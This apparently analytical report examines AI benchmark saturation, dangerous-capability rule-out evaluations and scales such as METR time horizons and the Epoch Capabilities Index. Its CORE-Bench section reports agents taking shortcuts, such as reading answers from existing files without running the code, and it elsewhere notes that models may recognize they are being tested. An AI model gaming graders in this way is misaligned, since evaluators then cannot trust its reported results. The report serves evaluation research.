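| SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% (about August 2025) | 95.5% (June 2026) | Saturated among the top three models |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% (eight months later) | Rose fast; still separated models, but about 30% of tasks were broken |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gained 30 points in one year | 59.0% without tools (June 2026) | Rose fast |
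| Terminal-Bench | 20% (2025) | 77.3% (2026) | Rose fast |
| Agents' Last Exam | 23.8% (June 2026) | 45.9% on version 1.1 (late 2026) | Rose fast, then stagnated |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | Rose fast; leader far ahead |

The GPQA Diamond scores up to 2025 come from Epoch AI. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives the 2026 score and the June 2026 result for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports the Terminal-Bench figures, and CloudTweaks reports the yearly gain on Humanity's Last Exam. The other June 2026 scores come from R&D World.

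The top score on Agents' Last Exam is well below the maximum, but the benchmark still can't rank the leading models. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard, first and fifth place are 4.1 points apart, or 5 tasks out of 122, and the standard error of that gap is about 6 points. The Remote Labor Index distinguishes its leader more clearly, since the leader scores almost twice as much as the next model. If ability kept rising at the past year's pace, the top score would pass 90% in about ten months, though changes in elicitation make that a rough guess.

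### Telling the causes apart

An evaluator who suspects contamination can write new items and compare a model's scores on the old and new sets. The sets must be equally difficult, which the evaluator can check with models trained before either set existed. If those models do equally well on both and a recent model does worse on the new items, the recent model has probably benefited from exposure to the old ones. This effect is hard to detect with small sets. With 200 items in each, a fall from 90% to 85% could be due to chance, and the drop would have to be about 6.5 points or more to distinguish it from chance.

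Fresh items in the same format won't show whether developers have trained for that type of task. To find out, the evaluator should test the same ability in another form, for example by asking the model to change a large existing program instead of solving a self-contained coding puzzle. A model that keeps its score on fresh puzzles but does badly at changing the program has learned the task type better than the wider skill.

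To find faulty items, experts should read the items that the best models fail and a random sample of those they pass, since a lax test can pass a wrong answer. Item-response models can reduce the number of items to read. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026) fits one with a separate slope for each item and looks for "reversed" items, on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones. A wrong answer key is one likely cause. The method used only 11 AI models, so the items it flags are better treated as suggestions for what to check.

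Comparing old and new tests can show whether a tie comes from the test or from the models. If two models tie on the old test but separate on a harder one, the old test has become too easy to distinguish them. Gaps in points can make an old test look worse at separating models than it is. In R&D World's figures, Mythos 5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 6.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, the older test, and by 11.1 on SWE-Bench Pro. On the item-response scale, the lead is 1.0 unit on SWE-bench Verified and 0.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, and chance could explain the difference between those two leads. The gap in points was smaller on SWE-bench Verified because scores there were closer to the maximum.

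None of these checks measures how much each cause contributes to saturation in general. The causes all accumulate with age, because an older benchmark has faced better models, more targeted training and more chances to leak, and critics have had longer to find its mistakes. In the 60-benchmark study, Akhtar and colleagues found more saturation among the 40 benchmarks with documented quality problems, but those were also older, at 51.5 months on average compared with 30.9 for the rest. They state that their analysis doesn't identify the causal mechanism.

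Benchmark authors could settle part of the question by publishing a random half of their items, withholding the other half, and comparing each new model's scores on the two. The Remote Labor Index already has a public and a private set, but the public set has only ten projects. At a score near 41%, the margin of error on that set alone would be about 30 points either way.

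## Replacing or extending a saturated test

An evaluator whose test no longer separates the best models can keep it for a narrower purpose, retire it or add harder items. The best choice depends on the claim the test was supporting. A buyer who only wants to know that an update hasn't broken anything may not need a new test. A developer who cited models' failures on the test as proof that they lacked a dangerous ability has lost that evidence, and harder items may not restore it for long.

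### Keeping, retiring or extending the old test

An old test can still catch regressions, which are losses of ability between versions of a system. Scores near the ceiling vary little by chance, so small drops are easier to detect. On a 200-item test, a model that scored 98% would have to fall to about 94% before chance became an unlikely explanation, while a model that scored 50% would have to fall to about 40%. But the fall from 98% is 1.1 units on the item-response scale, and the fall from 50% is only 0.4. A saturated test is therefore good at catching a broken tool or a lost skill but likely to miss a slight general decline.

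Developers often retire a benchmark by no longer mentioning it. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) traces MMLU scores from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the benchmark's questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly, and AI companies have stopped reporting it. Retiring a benchmark saves money, but nobody can then compare a model tested only on the new benchmark with one tested only on the old. Evaluators can avoid this by running several models on both benchmarks before dropping the old one.

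Adding a small number of harder items can extend a saturated test while keeping scores on the old items comparable with earlier results. Suppose the top models score 98% on 200 old items, and an expert writes 50 new ones that they get right half the time. By the formula given earlier, the 50 new items provide about three times as much information about those models as the 200 old ones. The evaluator should report the two sets separately, because the pooled score of 88% couldn't be compared with any previously published score.

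Hard items are expensive, though. METR pays programmers to do the tasks in its software test suite to measure how long each one takes a person. In January 2026 it increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Claude Opus 4.6, released the next month, solved some of the hardest. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for the length of task the model could complete ran from 5 to 66 hours, because too few tasks were left that the model couldn't do.

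METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do it. Two human baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and more if some attempts failed. Those hours would cost $160,000 at METR's minimum rate, and over a million dollars if the specialists charged more than about $310 an hour. Writing and checking the tasks would cost extra.

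### Secret and rotating test sets

The main attraction of the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST launched in July 2026, is that its test data is secret, so developers can't train on it. An organization gives NIST a dataset that nobody else can obtain and a task to perform on it. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment and publishes the scores. The organization learns how well leading models do its kind of work without having to build a test.

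AITE is still small. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes a launch with three tests and results from one model, and plans to grow in phases to hundreds of tests. The first three involve images of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos. In its *FAQs*, NIST warns readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks. Every published score is supposed to include a measure of uncertainty.

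Someone still has to hold both the model and the data. In AITE, NIST holds them and promises to protect them as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. In March, NIST also announced a research agreement on evaluation methods that suit both AI developers and data owners. AgentScout's *NIST CAISI Partners with OpenMined for Secure AI Evaluation Methods* (2026) identifies the partner as OpenMined and describes the aim as audits that expose neither proprietary algorithms nor training data. Many evaluators have a weaker arrangement, in which they send their items to a model on the developer's servers. The developer receives every item, and secrecy depends on its promise not to use them.

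Even perfect secrecy only prevents models from memorizing test items. Developers can still train for the same type of task, models may still recognize that they are being tested, and hidden tests can still become saturated. Developers can also submit many versions of a model and advertise the best score. If 20 versions would each get 90% of such items right, the luckiest could score about 94% on a 200-item test, or somewhat less if they tend to miss the same items. Limiting the number of submissions reduces this advantage. Secrecy also makes mistakes in the test harder to find. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro by auditing the public ones, which outsiders couldn't have done with a sealed set.

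Rotation deals with leaks and, in part, with hidden mistakes. The evaluator adds new items at regular intervals and publishes the ones they replace, so that critics can check them. If a quarter of the items change every three months, no leaked item stays in the test for more than a year. A new batch may be easier than the last, which would look like progress, so the evaluator should check its difficulty with a few older models. The evaluator also has to keep writing new items, which makes rotation more practical for short questions than for tasks that take an expert a week.

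### What CORE-Bench still showed

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators give up on saturated tests too early. Its example is CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45 tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. In each task, an AI agent has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, with only a README file for instructions. The benchmark became saturated when the researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted an agent built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold. The agent scored close to 100% after he corrected a few grading errors.

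Nadgir and colleagues used AI models to search the agents' logs for suspicious steps, then read every failure and every flagged task themselves. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. A typical shortcut let the agent read the answer from an existing file without running the code. Weaker agents had seldom got far enough to expose these problems. The corrected version has 39 tasks, 10 of them new, and it is saturated too. The best agent solved all 39 and five others solved 38, so the shortcuts evidently weren't the main reason for the high scores.

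Nadgir and colleagues next tried 19 tasks, mostly from fields that the benchmark hadn't covered, such as physics and engineering. They conclude that saturation extends to these fields, because the top five of 12 agents were again statistically indistinguishable. The evidence for this is weak. The 12 agents averaged 94% on the corrected benchmark and 91% on the new tasks, and even a perfect score on 19 tasks is compatible with a true accuracy of 83%. They also removed five tasks after final checks that covered only failed attempts, which tends to raise scores.

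Agents with the same accuracy differed in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting both solved 38 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.

The reliability results are less encouraging. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times each and asked them afterwards how confident they were. The more accurate agents were also more consistent. They succeeded 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%, and none could tell its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. Their confidence fell as more of their commands failed, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to whether they succeeded. A user therefore can't save time by checking only the results that the agent doubts.

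Scaffolds made the largest difference of all:

| Model | Model developer's own scaffold | CORE-Agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 100% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 51.3% | 84.6% |

CORE-Agent, an open-source scaffold, produced both the best and the worst score in the study. Reasoning settings varied between some of these runs, and Opus 4.6's lead with CORE-Agent is only three tasks, which could be due to chance, but chance can't explain GPT-5.4's loss of 17 tasks at the same reasoning setting. Equal scores could also hide different abilities. Opus 4.5 solved 32 tasks with both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. Based on the logs, one possible reason some scaffolds did better is how their agents handled the original code. Agents that repaired it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68%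 for those that rewrote it from scratch, and the gap was about the same on tasks where agents had tried both.

Finally, Nadgir and colleagues measured how much an agent helps people. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with GPT-5.4 and 25 without any generative AI. They assigned the papers at random and stopped each session after three hours. Sessions without AI lasted 2.1 times as long, and the true ratio is probably higher, because five of those sessions hit the time limit and no AI session did. In 19 of the 25 AI sessions, the agent did everything itself after a person started it, so the trial mostly measured automation.

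The agent also got past obstacles more reliably than people working alone. It at least partly resolved all but 2 of the 114 it met, while people left 11 of 60 unresolved. But the trial couldn't show whether the results were correct, because nobody had independently verified the right answers. The faster results may have been less accurate. The participants also knew when they had AI and had co-written the study, so their expectations may have affected how hard they worked. I think the log analysis is the most useful part for other evaluators, since it needs no new tasks and can reveal that a high score is undeserved.

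### Unsolved problems and real work

Evaluators can also test models on problems that nobody has solved. These problems have no answer key to leak, and their difficulty isn't limited by what the test's authors know. Mathematics suits this approach best, because experts or proof-checking software can verify a solution. The FrontierMath benchmark includes a set of open problems, and the First Proof project collects others.

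However, each problem works only once. After a model solves it, the solution may enter the training data of later models, and their success would then mean little. To compare models fairly, evaluators must give them all the same new batch at the same time. Next year's models will need another batch, and nobody can be sure that the two are equally hard. Failures are also hard to interpret, because an unsolved problem may be slightly or far beyond today's models.

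Real work has no fixed ceiling either, and it includes much that benchmarks leave out. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other people, that the goals can change partway through, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. When Anthropic looked at how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6, it found that the model failed to complete a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. That is good evidence that the model couldn't yet replace such a researcher, but Anthropic gives no count, and outsiders can't repeat the exercise. Like an open problem, a work task can't be reused as a test once it is done, because the finished work stays in the company's files, where the next model can find it.

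### When a test has to show that an ability is absent

A test meant to rule out a dangerous ability uses tasks that any model with the ability should manage, so a model that fails them probably lacks it. A model that passes may still lack the ability, because the tasks are easier than the dangerous activity itself, but the test no longer gives a reason to think so.

Suppose an evaluator gives a new model a 10% chance of having the ability, and expects any model that has it to pass the test 99% of the time. If models without the ability pass only 10% of the time, a failure reduces that chance to about 0.1%. A few years later, models without the ability may pass 90% of the time, and a pass then raises the estimate only from 10% to about 11%. Harder tasks help for a while, but they cost more to write and grade as they get closer to the dangerous activity, and some would be too dangerous to run.

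Anthropic reached this point in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. It needed to know whether the model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", a threshold that triggers extra safeguards. The model had saturated most of its automated tests for this, though not all:

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times; 427 with an experimental scaffold |
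| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Small research projects | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Forecasting, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler for a new language | 90% of complex tests | 65.8% |

Anthropic said that the suite no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out the ability. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff, including researchers and people in infrastructure and maintenance. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said it was likely or already possible. It reports that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic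 on reflection, and it gave the final result as 0 of 16.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious weaknesses in this survey. The most skeptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw a 40% chance would have counted as a no. Respondents could see from the title and introduction that the survey would help to rule the threshold in or out, and one heading was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic questioned only the five people whose answers implied high risk, and one of them never directly withdrew the original answer. If Anthropic had also questioned the other eleven, some of them might have changed their answers toward higher risk.

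METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this largely on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. Evidence from public use exists only after release, so it can't help a developer decide whether to release a model.

### What developers do in late 2026

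Anthropic still relies on comparisons with its own staff. In April, it reported another internal survey for Claude Mythos Preview, along with examples of where the model fell short of Anthropic's researchers and engineers. In July, it judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold because the model was "not close to substituting for" them. Saturation now affects tests for other risks too. Anthropic says that a test of running influence campaigns appears saturated. On that test, in September, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation.

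Outside assessors have gained more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis.

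This access changed what the public knew. In August, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

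Readers still have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to bring in evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published their models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text and requires no test tasks. But pretraining loss leaves out whatever a model learns from later reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

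### Comparing the substitutes

An uplift study compares people who have access to a model with people who don't. In red teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The examples below all concern Anthropic's models. For comparison, the last row shows the cost of a harder benchmark.

| Method | Time | Work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift study (creative biology, Opus 4.6) | Three days, plus recruiting and grading | 20 biologists, up to 400 hours in total | Small groups; other users might get more from the model |
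| Staff survey (Opus 4.6) | Short | 16 people's answers, plus follow-up | Opinions of the developer's own employees |
| Red teaming by a government institute (Opus 4.6) | One week | Not stated | Depends on the experts' skill and judgment |
| Outside review of a risk report | Seven weeks | A small team | Developer chooses the evidence and could veto publication |
| Outside assessment at the developer | Eleven weeks | About 1,100 hours | Developer can remove evidence from the published report |
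| 50 new 32-hour tasks | Probably months | Over 3,200 hours for human baselines alone | Models may soon outgrow them |

Uplift studies give the most direct evidence about misuse, and Anthropic's were still informative after some of its automated biology tests had saturated. Opus 4.6 exceeded the rule-out threshold on all six tasks in one computational biology set. But when biologists used it to plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus, their protocols contained an average of 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anything above 1.8 would have been enough for Anthropic to consider the ability ruled out.

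That trial also shows that comparisons between models can be fragile. Biologists who had used the older Opus 4.5 averaged fewer critical failures (5.6 instead of 6.6), but they had four days for the task instead of three. Anthropic had also lowered its threshold from 4.5 failures to 1.8 after consulting experts, which made the ability easier to rule out. The change didn't affect this result, since 6.6 is above both thresholds, but developers should set them before seeing any results.

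Staff surveys are fast and cheap enough to repeat for every model. METR recommends improving them by asking more people, wording the questions neutrally and letting respondents give any percentage, or at least offering an option such as "<1% chance". These changes would take little extra work. Better wording won't remove the conflict of interest, though, and METR doubts that people accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

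Outside assessment is the best way to address that conflict, but it is slow. METR's review of the February report ran from March 6 to April 27, and by then Anthropic had described a stronger model, Mythos Preview. For a release decision only weeks away, a developer could combine a better survey with red teaming, starting from uplift studies and outside assessments of the previous model.

All of these methods can rule out an ability only while the model lacks it. Anthropic called its conclusion about Opus 4.6 a "gray zone" and expected models to cross the threshold soon. It therefore also prepared a report on the model's sabotage risk and the safeguards against it, as its policy requires for models that have crossed the threshold. It had already promised such reports for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its compliance wouldn't depend on a difficult judgment about what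 the model could do. The evaluator then has to test whether the safeguards work and can no longer rely on the model's failure for reassurance.

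## Measuring on scales without a fixed top

The research groups METR and Epoch AI avoid the ceiling of percentage scores by publishing scales with no maximum. METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can manage, and Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one index. Either scale can keep rising only while someone supplies tasks that the best models sometimes fail.

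### From task times to a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR calculates it from a suite of software tasks. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take a person from about a second to more than 20 hours.

For most tasks, METR times several software engineers and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. Successful attempts of two and eight hours would give a length of four hours. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and a program marks every attempt pass or fail.

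METR (2026) assumes that the chance of success on a task of length *t* follows this curve:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

This is the item-response curve again, with the logarithm of human time as the item's difficulty. The values of *h* and β are those that best fit the model's passes and failures. *P* is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer.

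Take a model with an *h* of 4 hours and a β of 1:

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

The model's 50% horizon is 4 hours and its 80% horizon is 1 hour. If its curve were flatter, with a β of 0.6, the 50% horizon would still be 4 hours, but the 80% horizon would be only 24 minutes. The 80% figure therefore matters more to someone who needs reliable work, but it is less certain than it looks, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and METR can't estimate the 80% horizon separately from the 50% one. A model that gets better at very long tasks can have a flatter curve as a result, and therefore a lower 80% horizon.

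### Why the scale still needs hard tasks

Suppose the evaluator of this model has only 15-minute and 1-hour tasks, 100 of each. If the model passes 94 of the shorter tasks and 80 of the longer ones, extending the curve gives a horizon of about 4 hours. If it passes 92 and 83, the estimate is 13 hours, and if it passes 96 and 77, it is 2.3 hours. The highest and lowest estimates differ more than fivefold, though each results from changing only two or three outcomes in each group, because the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks measured. A hundred 4-hour tasks would estimate the horizon far more precisely, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.7 to 5.9 hours even with one attempt at each, if the slope were known.

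The same problem explains why METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, had a wide interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that METR expected to take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The lengths of the longest tasks were also uncertain, because only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

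In March, METR tried other reasonable ways of analyzing the same results. The table converts its percentage changes into hours for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use only the private tasks | 7.2 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | About 10 to 11 hours |
| Fit other curve shapes | Down to about 8 hours |
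| Correct for errors in task lengths | About 8 hours, but anywhere from 5 to 12 |

The second row shows a shorter 50% horizon even though the model's record is better. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the standard curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter, which lengthens the 50% horizon. Without them the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls to 9 hours, while the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to more than 2 hours.

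The private-task result comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, five public AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. These tasks added nearly five hours to the estimate. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the model is simply strong at this kind of optimization. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, and almost all of its alternative estimates stayed within the published interval. Most were below 12 hours, though, so 12 was probably somewhat high.

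### METR's November update

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. The researchers estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

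The 27 hours isn't directly comparable with Opus 4.6's 12. If horizons double every 3.6 months, 27 hours in November corresponds to about 5 hours in February, just below the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval. The new tasks may be harder for AI than old ones of the same length, or the earlier estimate may have been too high. The discrepancy matters for forecasting. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, but after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra guessed it would be over 100. The January forecast now looks closer, at least for public models on METR's new tasks.

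METR also gave models tasks that call for judgment, and the results were weaker. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. No program can check such work, so it is hard to train for. The first result also means that evaluators can't yet leave the expensive job of designing harder tests to models.

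Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. But the 27-hour figure covers only work with checkable answers, and anyone who applies it to research as a whole is assuming that models' judgment is improving as quickly.

### Whether an hour means the same thing everywhere

A chart of time horizons usually has a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling takes up the same distance, so readers naturally take equal distances as equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested this reading with data on 26 AI models and the 228 tasks. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time it takes doubles. Nguyen and Fithian let that amount vary, and estimated each task's difficulty from which models had solved it.

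Difficulty was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A model that can do 3-minute tasks is therefore close to doing 30-minute ones, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain in ability, even though both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart. The bent curve also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a straight line did on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used.

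The correction matters mostly for models from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fell between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the straight and bent curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons almost perfectly match their own estimates of the models' abilities once both are on the same scale, so the chart may be a better record of ability than of time. They warn that nobody knows whether the line stays straight beyond the 30 hours or so that the tasks cover. It could flatten again, and models would then quickly progress to longer tasks without having improved much.

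The second check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. If METR's timings were all too long or too short by about as much as one skilled person's time differs from another's, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours would become either 5 or 28 hours.

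The trend would not change if METR's task times were all wrong by the same factor. If every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is half as long too, but the time needed to double it stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which can't be ruled out without more data from METR. The times for hard tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and horizons would really be growing faster than the chart shows.

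Another bias comes from leaving out failed human attempts. The people who succeed are probably faster than those who give up, so the recorded times are likely to be too short. Taking failures into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's correction for errors in task lengths lowered them, by about 30% for Opus 4.6, though that figure is very uncertain. No one has combined the two corrections, so the direction of the net error is unclear.

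Changing the tasks can change the trend even when human times are stable. When METR replaced its original suite with the 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new suite lowered the horizons of two older GPT-4 models by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The switch affected the trend more than anything in ErnestScribbler's analysis. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which is hard to avoid without fixed rules for choosing them.

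Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which it only weakly predicted AI success on questions about videos and on a broad range of office and other paid work. It is a better guide in mathematics. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculates horizons for a set of mathematical programming puzzles and finds that fitting a quite different curve ranks the models in much the same order. But the paper treats its horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the people used for comparison and the mix of problems. A model with a two-hour horizon in mathematics may therefore have a different horizon in other fields.

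### Joining benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids human times altogether. It combines 41 benchmarks, few of which any one model has taken, by using the models that have taken several. Suppose that all the benchmarks follow the same item-response curve, with a slope of 1:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (old) | 50% | – |
| Model B | 88% | 50% |
| Model C (new) | – | 88% |

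On the first benchmark, B is 2 units better than A. Judging by B's scores on both, the second benchmark is 2 units harder than the first. On the second, C is 2 units better than B, so C is 4 units better than A, although A and C never took the same test. The real calculation fits every score at once and gives each benchmark its own slope.

Epoch AI keeps saturated benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K in the index because they connect today's models with much earlier ones. Harder tests determine where the leading models fall on the scale.

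This method is vulnerable to errors in the scores of B, the model that links the two benchmarks. Suppose that B had seen the first benchmark in training and would otherwise have scored only 73% on it. B is then only 1 unit better than A, the second benchmark is only 1 unit harder than the first, and C's lead over A is 3 units instead of 4. B's contamination has distorted C's score, even though C never took the contaminated test. A single bad score does less harm with 41 benchmarks and many models, but averaging won't remove the error if developers generally train for the older public tests.

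In 2026 Epoch AI changed the statistics behind the index to a Bayesian model. The model starts with a range of plausible values for each ability and difficulty, then narrows the ranges using the observed scores. It produces thousands of complete sets of values that fit the data. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes two benefits of the change, better-justified uncertainty estimates and the ability to compare models directly. The new uncertainty estimates are not necessarily narrower.

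The direct comparison is more useful for ranking. Suppose two models are 3 points apart and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −1 to +7 points, and the order would be uncertain. But two models that took the same benchmarks share some of their errors, since a benchmark that is harder than Epoch AI estimates makes both look worse than they are. With a correlation of 0.7, the interval narrows to 0.7 to 5.3 points, and the higher-scoring model is probably better. Readers can't work this out from two separate error bars, but Epoch AI can by checking how often one model beats the other across the thousands of sets.

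Saturation can still affect the index through perfect scores. On an item-response curve, a score of 100% implies infinite ability, so the analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower score. With a slope of 1, replacing it with 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026) found that this choice affects the results in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. It matters most for the strongest models, which have the most perfect scores. Epoch AI could reduce the problem by accounting for the number of items in each benchmark, because 100% on 30 items is much weaker evidence of high ability than 100% on 3,000.

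### What a few index points mean

Unlike the hours on METR's chart, index points have no meaning outside the index. A model at 160 isn't 3% better than one at 155. The gap can only be translated into expected differences in benchmark scores, which vary widely.

On the scale Ho and colleagues used when they introduced the method, a gap of 0.1 units is about two months of progress for the best models. If the weaker of two models separated by that gap scored 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 4, the stronger one would score 60%. With a slope of 1, it would score 52.5%. If the weaker model already scored 97% on the benchmark with a slope of 4, the stronger one would score 98%. A buyer could easily notice the 10-point difference but would probably miss the other two.

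A small gap can also hide a difference in the models' strengths. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as the general one. In its example, a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical 160 model but worse on the rest. For mathematical work, that model is a better choice than one that scores 157 on both. The number of tests behind a score also matters, since a model needs results from only four benchmarks to get a general score.

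Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no interval scale, meaning one on which each extra unit always represents the same improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in time horizons is an example. Lewis's objection also applies to the index, whose units come from the benchmarks that people happened to build. The objection leaves rankings mostly intact but undermines statements such as "progress this year was twice as large as last year".

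### Trends, rankings and upper bounds

Both scales are most useful for showing trends, which individual benchmarks can't follow for long. Time horizons have grown rapidly under every analysis described here, and errors in the human times barely change the pace. The exact rate is less certain. METR's January figures gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024, so any rate should be quoted with the dates and set of tasks it covers.

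Extending the trend into the future is much riskier. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data. All four fit about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely. More precise horizon estimates for today's models wouldn't necessarily show which curve is right.

The index is usually better for ranking models. It covers more kinds of work, and its new method estimates the gap between two models directly. METR's standard method calculates each model's interval separately, and the intervals are wide. In January, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes (interval 117 to 480) and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729). Both models attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task could distinguish them better than their overlapping intervals suggest.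 For a particular job, a buyer will still learn more from a benchmark that resembles the work than from either scale.

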